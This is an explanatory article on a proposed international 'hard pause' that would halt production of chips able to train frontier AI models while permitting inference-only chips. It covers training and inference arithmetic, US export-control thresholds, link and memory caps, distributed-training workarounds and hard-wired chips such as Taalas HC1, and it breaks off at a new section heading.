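# The hard pause on AI chips: stopping production of chips that can train frontier models while still making chips that run approved ones

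## Why a pause on AI training might be enforced through chips

A hard pause on AI chips is a proposed international halt to the manufacture of chips that can train frontier AI models, meaning models at least as capable as the best built so far. Factories would still make chips that run approved models fast but cannot practically train new ones. An interdisciplinary group, including the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described the design in an October 2026 report. The group found that a global pause on training frontier models is feasible and sustainable.

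### Training and inference

A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. In a chatbot, the input is text split into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a prediction of the next token.

Training sets or changes a model's weights. The computer runs a passage of text through the model, compares each predicted token with the real one, works out what small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages of training adjust the same weights using other material, such as graded attempts at programming tasks. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers, using the weights without changing them.

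Engineers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two rules of thumb give the scale, for a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

- training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP in total
- inference ≈ 2 × N FLOP for each token read or written

Inference costs one multiplication and one addition per weight, hence the two. Training does the same and then works backwards through the model to find the corrections, which adds about four more. (Some models use only part of their weights for any given token, and N then counts only that part.)

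Training an illustrative model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 4,750 years to train the model, and 20,000 working together would need about three months. Generating a 1,000-token answer with the same model takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, or one second of one H100's peak output.

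Training a model is a single job that thousands of chips have to work on in sync, exchanging data as they go. Serving a popular model to hundreds of millions of people can take more computation in total than training it did, but that work divides into separate jobs, and a chip answering one user doesn't need to exchange data with a chip answering another.

### What an AI chip does

An AI chip contains thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply and add large grids of numbers at the same time. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, such chips are typically tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than the processors in ordinary computers. It also says that an H100 costs around $30,000 and has to run in a data center because of its power and cooling needs. Rules aimed at these chips would therefore barely affect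 laptops or phones.

A chip's arithmetic units sit idle unless numbers reach them quickly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. The illustrative model, stored at one byte per weight, fills 500 gigabytes, so even inference needs at least seven H100s to hold one copy. Training needs far more memory because it also stores a correction for every weight and running averages of earlier corrections. At 16 bytes per weight, a common figure, training the model takes 8 terabytes, the memory of a hundred H100s.

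The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips. In a large training run, different chips process different text, then combine their corrections to the model before the next step begins, so one slow link delays them all. Inference also uses the interconnect, but mainly within the small group of chips that shares one copy of the model.

Any chip that can run a model can in principle also train one, since both tasks reduce to multiplication and addition. The hard pause therefore separates the two kinds of chip by whether, in practice, the chips someone could obtain would train a model in a useful time.

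### Why chips are an attractive point of control

A frontier model requires data, training methods, skilled people and chips, and most of these are poor targets for a treaty. Code, papers and model weights cost nothing to copy. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody can recall a model's weights once they leak. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that inspectors can locate and count. They can't be sent over the internet, and each additional chip costs as much as the first.

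Few firms can make advanced AI chips. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, notes that manufacturers make all top-tier AI chips with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines. *How a pause on frontier AI could work*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, argues that this kind of concentration makes a halt on training-capable chips possible. *If Anyone Builds It* goes further and calls stopping production "simple", saying that fairly minimal monitoring of a few key suppliers would prevent secret supply chains.

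All of these sources favor a pause or at least think one workable. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a policy paper from a Washington security think tank, is instead about putting scarce chips to their best use, but it describes the supply chain in similar terms. It found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. If the world's largest companies cannot quickly get more chips with money and official support, a government trying to build a secret supply would presumably find it harder.

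Advocates disagree about whether to monitor the chips or the factories that make them. The LessWrong post argues that it is easy to hide a data center but hard to hide a chip factory. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, a Substack essay, argues that data centers are hard to hide because they need so much energy and cooling, so it is already known where the vast majority of AI chips are. Much of this disagreement is about size. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 20,000 chips in the example above draw up to 14 megawatts before cooling, about as much as ten thousand American homes. A hundred chips draw up to 70 kilowatts and fit in a few server cabinets. A frontier training site is therefore hard to conceal today, but a small cluster isn't, and small clusters matter more as training methods improve. Factories for advanced chips are conspicuous whether the chips go to large sites or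 small clusters.

### From the 2023 letter to the calls of September 2026

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". According to *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, the letter asked laboratories to immediately stop training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The leading laboratories did not stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of a debate on the subject, reported that the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible or whether it would help. They came closer to agreeing on enforcement, in which governments would monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries outside the agreement. This plan already relied on controlling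 chips, but it would have let production continue.

By 2026 some of the companies were asking for help in slowing down. According to Fudan University, Anthropic proposed a mechanism for leading laboratories to slow or pause frontier training together, and argued that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less. On July 28 employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the number of signatories, which has since grown to 1,386 and includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories argue that the companies may be close to automating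 AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

The statement calls for tools but doesn't specify how to use them. IFP, a US policy institute, said "pacing" was vague enough to cover many different measures and that the letter offered no specific justification for its claims. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. That definition covers both a delay of a few months and a halt of many years.

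On Saturday, September 12, Amodei called on AI companies, including Anthropic, to slow down. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that can train frontier models, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier, and President Trump rejected one the same weekend (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

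None of these company heads was asking for a hard pause. In a second essay, on November 30, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international deal. Anthropic did put off pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, but a company can reverse such a decision at any time.

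### Training runs, research and chip supply

Governments that wanted a binding pause would have to choose what to limit, and the obvious candidate is training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which governments prohibit runs above a set amount of computation and gather all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. They use hardware monitors to check that nobody is using the chips for prohibited training, and track new chips so that only monitored sites receive them. Inference on existing models stays legal, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers did train a dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor inference and find even small clusters able to run it. The paper concludes that never training the model would be far easier than containing it, which is the main reason to restrict training rather than use.

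A limit on training runs is vulnerable because existing chips can still be used to break it, and factories keep producing more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that during any pause, computing power keeps growing while both sides comply, so a secret program can reach the frozen frontier sooner even though the gap in capability has not changed.

As a rough calculation, suppose a country has computing power equal to a million H100s and hides 1% of it. The hidden chips, equal to 10,000 H100s, would finish the illustrative training run above in just under six months. If the country's stock quadruples during the pause, 1% of the larger stock would finish it in about six weeks. The time a violator needs to train a model beyond the permitted level is called the breakout time, and other governments have to detect the violation and respond within it.

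A limit on training computation becomes less effective as research improves training methods, because better methods let the same chips produce a more capable model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore treats limits on research separately, and finds them hard to check through chips. Monitoring covers only the chips that inspectors know about, so it cannot rule out progress made in a secret data center. Requests to models could also be screened to catch research carried out by AI, but inference needs relatively few chips, so the screening would have to cover nearly every relevant cluster to be reliable.

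AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* instead proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and the right to read internal messages and work logs. These inspections could begin without new technology, but they would cover only laboratories that the inspectors know about. Some plans combine several limits. Semafor describes Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, as a temporary US-Chinese pause on frontier research. Under that plan, inspectors also count chips and confine training to audited clusters.

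The hard pause would stop production of training-capable chips, ending the growth in computing power that shortens breakout time. It would be enforced at a small number of factories, so no one would have to monitor what every chip in the world is computing. Other proposals go further. The LessWrong post calls for a full halt on making and selling new AI accelerators, and the Substack essay would also eliminate existing chips and the factories. IFP objects that a proposed ban on AI data centers would slow AI research but also deny people new computing capacity for other problems, and the same objection applies to these broader measures. The hard pause would address it by allowing continued production of inference-only chips, provided that engineers can build a chip that runs models well but trains them poorly.

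Halting production of training chips would not remove the ones already in data centers, which could still train frontier models. It also would not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with those chips.

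## What the October 2026 report proposes

Under the October report's design, countries would also phase out "most or all" of the training-capable chips already in data centers and replace them with inference-only chips. Weinberg (2026) quotes this definition in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. The report's name for the design is a "hardwired pause", and "hard pause" is a shorter form.

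The Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led by Fithian and Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, drafted the report. The two also organize Berkeley AI Risk, a community of faculty and students there. One of its key questions is whether people could collectively decide against autonomous, generally intelligent AI, as they have decided against human cloning and the spread of nuclear weapons. The working group asks a narrower question, whether a pause could last at least a decade if world leaders were willing to pause, and concludes that it could.

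### Leaders who would pause if others did

The working group assumes that leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident either that other countries were pausing too or that someone would detect violations within a reasonable time. Its finding is therefore about whether willing governments could carry out a pause, not whether governments will become willing.

A simple model shows how much work this assumption does. Suppose two countries each choose whether to pause or keep developing AI, and one country's leader values the possible outcomes as follows (the numbers are only illustrative):

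- both countries pause: 10
- the leader's country develops while the other pauses: 7
- both countries develop: 4
- the leader's country pauses while the other develops: 0

If the leader thinks the other country will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 10p on average and developing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p). Pausing is better only if p is above about 57%, so even a leader who prefers a joint pause will refuse one if the other country seems about 50% likely to cheat.

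Suppose inspectors would catch a violation early enough for the leader's country to resume development only slightly behind. Pausing while the other country cheats is then worth, say, 3 instead of 0, and the leader needs only 25% confidence that the other country will pause. This is why the working group can accept reliable detection as an alternative to trust.

The result changes if a leader values developing alone at 12, above a joint pause. Being certain that the other country is pausing then gives the leader a reason to go ahead, and only a large enough penalty would change the leader's mind. The working group's finding assumes that leaders prefer a joint pause, so it does not cover this case. Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September suggests that the assumption does not currently hold in the United States, though a leader may refuse publicly either out of distrust of rivals or simply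 from a desire to win.

Weinberg describes the difficulty as a collective action problem and had been skeptical that a pause could overcome it. A month earlier, Weinberg had argued for a different approach to AI safety, using backups that do not depend on the internet. These would limit the damage from an AI disaster without requiring rival countries to agree, but they would not stop anyone from building more dangerous models.

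### What "not practically useful" means

The report describes inference-only chips as energy-efficient but "not practically useful for training new frontier AI models, even if stolen". The main difference from a limit on training runs is that this restriction would still apply to stolen chips.

The hardware monitors in *The Closing Window* restrict chips that can still train frontier models, so the restriction lasts only as long as the monitoring does. A government that expelled the inspectors and defeated the monitors would have working training chips the same day. Under a hard pause, that government would gain much less by seizing a data center of inference-only chips, because the limit would be built into the chips.

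Whether a chip can "practically" train a frontier model depends on how long the training would take and how many chips are available. Suppose an inference-only chip trained models at 1% of the speed of an H100. A thief with 20,000 of them would need about 24 years to train the 500-billion-weight model from the earlier example, compared with about three months on 20,000 H100s. But a country that had lawfully installed two million of the restricted chips to serve its population could also finish in about three months, if it managed to link them together. The standard therefore has to account for how many chips one party could assemble.

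### Why the design phases out existing chips

If the world had the equivalent of a million H100s when production stopped and retired 95% of them, the remaining 50,000 could still train the example model in about five weeks, so it matters a lot whether "most" or "all" of the stock is phased out. If governments keep some training-capable chips, they still need to monitor where those chips are and what they are computing, and inference-only chips are meant to make that monitoring less important.

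A ten-year pause also makes small hidden stocks of chips more useful. In a decade, 475 H100s could do the arithmetic for the same training run while drawing about 330 kilowatts, far less than a frontier training site. Chips would fail along the way, and inspectors would have ten years to find the project. But if better training methods cut the computation needed tenfold, the same chips would finish in one year.

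A company that handed over its training-capable chips could keep serving customers with the replacements, and its running costs might fall if these used less energy per answer. That would make the phase-out easier to accept for firms that mainly sell access to models, but it would offer little to a laboratory whose business depends on training new models.

### Approving models and setting an end date

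Inference-only chips have to run "approved models", so someone must decide which models qualify, and that decision affects safety as well as commerce. According to *The Closing Window*, if dangerous models existed, governments could look for prohibited work, such as developing biological weapons or automating AI research, or verify that chips run only approved, non-dangerous models. If engineers could build a chip that ran all other models too slowly to be useful, part of that verification would not need an inspector.

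An approval system would also have to handle updates. Companies routinely retrain models a little to correct faults, and each correction changes the weights. Requiring fresh approval for every change would slow repairs, but if small changes were exempt, a developer could try to improve a model's capabilities through a long series of them. Countries would need to agree on what counts as a repair rather than a new model, and on who would settle disputes.

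The working group judges a pause by whether it could last at least a decade, but such a pause would still need a rule for ending it. A fixed end date would be easy to verify but might arrive before anyone knew how to train stronger models safely. A safety condition would address the reason for pausing, but governments would have to agree on what counts as meeting it, and those that expected to gain from renewed training would have an interest in interpreting it leniently.

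## Deciding which chips may no longer be made

Chip factories would need a test they could apply to a design before production starts, and "not practically useful" for training is too vague. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, define inference-only hardware in similar terms, as "incapable of efficient model training". They judge that it would take significant effort to put into practice. A workable test has to measure something that training needs far more of than inference does.

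### What training needs and inference doesn't

Take a model with one trillion weights. Each token costs about 6 trillion FLOP in training and 2 trillion in inference, and the operations are nearly the same, so arithmetic per token doesn't separate the two tasks. The number of tokens does. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on this model would process about 83 trillion tokens, and a developer wants it finished within months. On H100s running at 40% of their peak, a 100-day run needs:

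- 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) ≈ 145,000 chips

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the training run for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, was about this size. The leading models of late 2026 probably took larger runs. The number of chips rises in proportion, so a run ten times this size would need 1.45 million H100-equivalents. *The Closing Window* says that training a frontier model typically takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few.

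Training also needs more memory than inference, though the gap is smaller. It usually takes 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its latest correction, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the two running averages. A model with one trillion weights therefore needs 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s. For inference, developers usually compress each weight to 8 or even 4 bits, so the model takes 0.5 to 1 terabyte and fits on 7 to 13 H100s. During inference, the chips must also store intermediate results for every token in every open conversation. At an illustrative 200 kilobytes per token, 50 conversations of 100,000 tokens each would take another terabyte.

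The largest difference is how many chips have to exchange data. A company might divide its 145,000 chips into about 565 groups of 256, with one copy of the model in each group. If the groups together process 60 million tokens per step, a step takes about six seconds. The groups then have to combine their corrections, which come to 2 terabytes per group. With a standard method, each group sends about 4 terabytes every step, an average of 2.5 gigabytes per second from each chip.

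The chips in a group may also exchange a lot of data during inference. Suppose this model calculates in 100 successive layers and passes 30,000 numbers per token from each layer to the next. If the group splits every layer among its chips, each chip sends at least 12 megabytes per token, or 12 gigabytes per second when the group writes 1,000 tokens per second. So inference needs fast links among a dozen or so chips, while training needs links among all 145,000.

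### How US export controls measure chips

The United States has set legal limits on AI chips since 2022. The purpose was to keep advanced computing from China's military, and the limits were never meant to permit inference while preventing training, but they show what happens when a government defines a chip by numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, scores chips by total processing performance (TPP):

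- TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's score is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of combined multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. The rate is doubled because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest score applies.

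The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's advanced logic circuits. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For chips that companies design or market for data centers, the rule requires a license for export to China and many other countries if any of these holds:

- TPP is at least 4,800
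- TPP is at least 2,400 and density is at least 1.6
- TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 3.2

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for exporting some chips to China. Officials had refused licenses for these exports by default. They now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read from and write to its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

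| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Peak 16-bit FLOP per byte of memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | 37 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 295 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 206 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | 218 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It scores just below 2,400 with a density of about 2.9, so it passed all three tests in the 2023 rule. It does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but has faster memory, which makes it good for running models. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200.

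The H20 is probably the closest any mass-produced chip has come to testing the hard pause's idea, but it isn't restricted enough. If they ran as efficiently as H100s, about 970,000 H20s could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days, and a large country might well buy that many for inference. In April 2025 the US government began to require licenses for the H20 as well. Nvidia said the government's stated concern was that Chinese buyers could use the chip in a supercomputer.

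### Limits on the chip itself

A cap on arithmetic speed is easy to check from a chip's design, but it makes training more expensive rather than impossible. The density test in the 2023 rule starts at a TPP of 1,600, so a designer could make a chip that scored 1,590, as small and dense as the technology allowed, and ten of them would match an H100. Under a lower cap, each training run would need more chips, but inference would also slow down, particularly when a model reads a long document and processes thousands of tokens at once. A lower cap would also cover chips for weather forecasting and engineering simulation. The 2023 rule protects most gaming hardware by exempting chips with a TPP below 4,800 that companies neither design nor market for data centers, but a treaty with that exemption would depend partly on how manufacturers described their chips.

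Memory bandwidth is the wrong thing to cap, because a cap like the one in the January 2026 rule would hurt inference more than training. Chips have to read all of a model's weights to write each token of an answer. Thirteen H100s can together read one terabyte of weights about 44 times a second, so with ordinary methods each user gets at most 44 tokens per second, however fast their arithmetic is. Training uses each reading of the weights for thousands of tokens, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the chips do arithmetic.

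A more promising test would be the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, shown in the last column of the table. An inference-only chip could have a low ratio, as the H20 does, and still generate answers quickly. But a limit on the ratio alone would let a designer double the chip's training speed by doubling both quantities, so the treaty would also need a cap on total arithmetic.

The example model takes 16 terabytes of memory to train and as little as one to run, so regulators could use a memory cap to restrict training while still allowing inference. A cap on each chip's memory would make poor use of this difference. With 8 gigabytes per chip, a group would need 125 chips just to hold the model for inference, and engineers could move some of the training data into the ordinary memory of the computers around the chips. A cap on the total memory of a group of chips works better. With 2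 terabytes, a group could hold the compressed model and serve several dozen long conversations, but could not hold a trillion-weight model in training. It would still have room to train a model of 125 billion weights, or a larger one if developers stored the running averages less precisely. The cap would also keep approved models from growing much beyond a trillion weights.

Regulators might also consider limiting the number formats a chip can use. Training has traditionally used 16-bit numbers, and inference increasingly uses 8 or 4 bits. A ban on fast 16-bit arithmetic would cover most training chips now in use, along with many chips for graphics and science, but it would not stay effective. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit arithmetic in 2024. In 2025, Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens mainly in 4-bit arithmetic,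 and it performed about as well as the same model trained in 8 bits. Engineers can also build a 16-bit multiplication from four 8-bit ones. The treaty could hardly ban fast low-precision arithmetic too, because inference chips need it.

### Limits on the links between chips

The first US rule, from October 2022, covered fast chips only if their links could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had nearly all the H100's arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. By 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that chips outside the original limits could provide nearly comparable training capability, and its new performance thresholds don't depend on link speed. Only a lightly controlled category kept a link limit, which was 150 gigabytes per second.

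All these limits are far too high to prevent training. In the trillion-weight example, combining the groups' corrections required an average of only 2.5 gigabytes per second from each chip, while inference inside a group required 12 gigabytes per second. A single cap on each chip's links would therefore stop fast inference before it stopped this part of training.

A better rule would distinguish links between chips in a small group from links to the outside. Suppose manufacturers sold inference-only chips in sealed groups of 16, with fast links inside and one external connection of 0.1 gigabytes per second, about the speed of an ordinary office network. That connection would be more than fast enough for text questions and answers, and could load a new one-terabyte model in under three hours. Training would require 16 groups to hold each copy of the model, and exchanging corrections between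 copies would take about 40 minutes after every six-second step.

A treaty would need to define a link carefully. The January 2026 rule counts all traffic in and out of a chip except traffic to other chips in the same package, the housing that holds several pieces of silicon together. Under a treaty with the same definition, a designer could keep adding chips to one package, and the traffic between them wouldn't count. The rule does close another gap by counting any memory traffic excluded from the links toward memory bandwidth. It doesn't cap link speed or the amount of memory in the package, but it requires exporters to report both and an independent laboratory to check them.

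### Reinforcement learning on inference chips

These limits are based on the assumption that training is one tightly connected job, which is less true of newer methods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and a training step adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, which takes 2N FLOP per token for a model with N weights, while training on them takes 6N per token. If developers train on every attempt, inference makes up a quarter of the arithmetic. If they keep only one attempt in eight, inference uses 16N FLOP for every 6N of training, or 73% of the total.

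Developers have been using more computation for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning and related work for its R1 model, released in January 2025. That was roughly 5% of the 2.8 million chip-hours it had used on the underlying model. Six months later, xAI said it had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4.

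This matters most to a violator that already has a frontier model, because it could skip pre-training and do only reinforcement learning. If that took 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the size of the example run, and inference made up 73% of that compute, the violator could run the inference on its lawful chips. The rest would need only about 20,000 training-capable H100s for 100 days.

Slow links would not prevent this kind of training, because the chips that write attempts need to receive little more than a new copy of the weights from time to time, and they send back text. In May 2025 the startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model it had trained this way on computers contributed from around the world. With 32 billion weights, it was far smaller than a frontier model.

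Inspectors would also find it hard to classify the work, because the same calculation on the same chip can both serve a customer and provide training data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power. In the paper's illustrative disclosure, a company uses 19% of its computing power to serve customers and also trains on 2% of that work.

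A chip that accepted only approved weights would make reinforcement learning harder, since every training step produces a new, unapproved model. A developer could still collect text from the approved model and train on it elsewhere, which is less effective but may be good enough for some purposes.

### Training across weakly linked sites

Other researchers have reduced how much communication training needs. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the copies exchange corrections. In early tests it cut communication about 500-fold with little loss of quality.

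The sealed groups would then need one 40-minute exchange after about every 50 minutes of calculation, so training would take less than twice as long as with fast links. This estimate is optimistic for the violator, because DiLoCo works less well as the number of separate copies grows, and this run would have hundreds. But a change in software could remove most of the effect of a limit that looked as if it made the links 400 times too slow for training.

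The memory cap would then matter more. Each copy of the model would still occupy 16 sealed groups, and every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. A copy has to process about 17,000 tokens per second to finish on time, which means sending roughly 1 gigabyte per second in each direction over a connection that can carry a tenth of that. Training would run about ten times slower, even with DiLoCo. This is a good reason to limit both memory and external links, since neither limit is sufficient alone.

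Research is weakening this protection too. The startup Pluralis reported in 2025 that it could compress this kind of traffic by up to 99% while training models with billions of weights. If this also worked for a much larger model with a trillion weights, the external connection would no longer be a bottleneck. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, across three continents using about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/8,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

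Tang and Tran describe the same difficulty with rented computing power. Members of their working group noted that if a customer could split a job across about ten clusters, governments might have to set monitoring thresholds ten times lower, which would subject many more researchers and ordinary businesses to monitoring. A chip treaty with a limit strict enough to prevent training across thousands of small groups of chips would likewise restrict a great deal of ordinary computing.

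### Setting a limit that lasts

A chip's hardware stays the same after it leaves the factory, but training methods keep improving. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 145,000 H100s to train today would take about 5,400 after three years and only two or three chips after ten years. At the fastest rate, it would take about 2,400 after one year.

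Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers have relied on a growing supply of chips for their experiments, but nobody knows how much more slowly. Governments could tighten the limit each year for new chips but not for chips they had already allowed, so they would have to choose a first limit that would still work in the last year of the pause. If methods kept improving even threefold a year, no limit that allowed useful inference would hold for a decade, so the hard pause also depends on slowing research.

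Any fixed formula also lets designers build chips right up to its limit, as they did with the H800 and H20. An alternative is to approve designs one at a time. Barnett and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check that factories make only authorized designs. US rules already take a similar approach by requiring factories to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest controls. A rule that took effect on November 19 narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer isn't approved or authorized, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A treaty could likewise treat every advanced data-center chip as training-capable until its designer proved otherwise.

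A treaty body should test whether a chip can train frontier models by having engineers try to train a model on it. Under the January 2026 rule, laboratories check a sample of chips against their stated specifications, which would reveal a false claim about memory but not a clever way to train. The treaty body could instead give independent engineers several thousand of the chips, full documentation and a few months, and measure the best training speed they achieve. It could repeat the test as methods improve, and withdraw approval for later production if training got faster.

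The result could also be used to calculate how many chips a country could safely have. If a chip ran at 1% of an H100's speed, and that held at larger scales, the 100-day example run would take 14.5 million chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's export controls already limit quantity, requiring that China receive no more than half as much computing power from a given product as US customers do. A treaty could set similar national quotas, with a large margin for better training methods. Only a complete moratorium on new AI chips, which Barnett and colleagues also describe, would avoid the need to distinguish chips that can train frontier models from those that run approved ones.

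## Designing chips that run approved models but cannot train new ones

Several companies already make chips mainly for inference, giving up some flexibility to gain speed or cut costs. A hard pause would need chips that also cannot train models, even if a later owner modifies them. Current products differ widely in how close they come to meeting that requirement.

### Weights built into the circuit

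An ordinary AI chip fetches each weight from memory before multiplying by it. A hard-wired chip is manufactured with the weights built into its circuit, beside the parts that do the multiplying, so it doesn't need to fetch them.

The Toronto startup Taalas has made a chip that runs an existing model but cannot train new ones. The chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that HC1 generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user. *Taalas HC1*, an article in the newsletter The Kaitchup, gives speeds on the same model of about 2,000 tokens per second for Cerebras's specialized chip and 600 for Groq's. If each weight took half a byte, an ordinary chip would have to read 68 terabytes per second from memory to match HC1, about 20 times what an H100 can.

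HC1 looks better when measured by speed for a single user than by total output. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA* explains that when a chip processes many users' requests together, it produces more tokens in total and each token costs less, but each user waits longer. Taalas claimed in February that HC1 was 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but an H200 can serve hundreds of users at once, so the gap in total output is probably much smaller.

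Training changes a model's weights, but the HC1's main weights are wired into the chip and can't be changed after it is made. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), the chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B. A government that seized a warehouse of HC1s therefore couldn't use them to train a new model or to run a dangerous one that someone had trained in secret. The HC1 also has a small writable area for add-on weights, which customers can use to adapt the model but not to replace it.

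Frontier models are much larger. Taalas says HC1 measures 815 square millimeters, which is close to the largest chip a lithography machine can normally print. Its next chip, HC2, is meant to hold about 20 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips, each wired with a different part of it. Wccftech's *This New AI Chipmaker Taalas Hard Wires AI Models Into Silicon* reports the company's figure of 12,000 tokens per second for one user of DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-weight model, across 30 chips. A measured result for a model of that size would be much stronger evidence.

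The links between hard-wired chips can be slow. If each chip holds two whole layers of the trillion-weight model, it only has to send on the output of the second layer, which is about 30,000 numbers per token. At one byte per number and 10,000 tokens per second for each user, that is 0.3 gigabytes per second for one user and 15 for fifty, while an H100's links can carry 900. Hard-wired chips could therefore run large models quickly under a limit on link speed that would make training very slow.

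Taalas makes chips with an AI model wired into the silicon. Only two of a chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, and the company says it needs only two months to turn a model it has never seen into hardware. It spent $30 million on its first product, with a team of 24. The main commercial drawback is that developers release better models every few months, and a hard-wired chip can't switch to them. During a pause, approved models would stay current for years, so this drawback would mostly disappear.

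Two other problems would remain. To fit the model onto HC1, Taalas compressed its weights to 3 and 6 bits, which made the answers somewhat worse. (HC2 uses a standard 4-bit format.) Long conversations are also difficult, because the chip has to store intermediate results for every token and has no high-bandwidth memory to hold them. Taalas measured HC1's speed with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, which is ordinary for an AI agent working on a large codebase, would need about 13 gigabytes for these results at the usual precision, far more than fits on a chip of ordinary size.

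The industry's solution so far is to pair chips that only run models with general-purpose chips. AMD (2026), which agreed in August to buy Taalas, plans systems that combine Taalas's chips with AMD's Instinct processors, which can train models. A hard pause would stop production of Instinct processors, so engineers would need to design a permitted chip to do the same work.

### Chips for one model architecture

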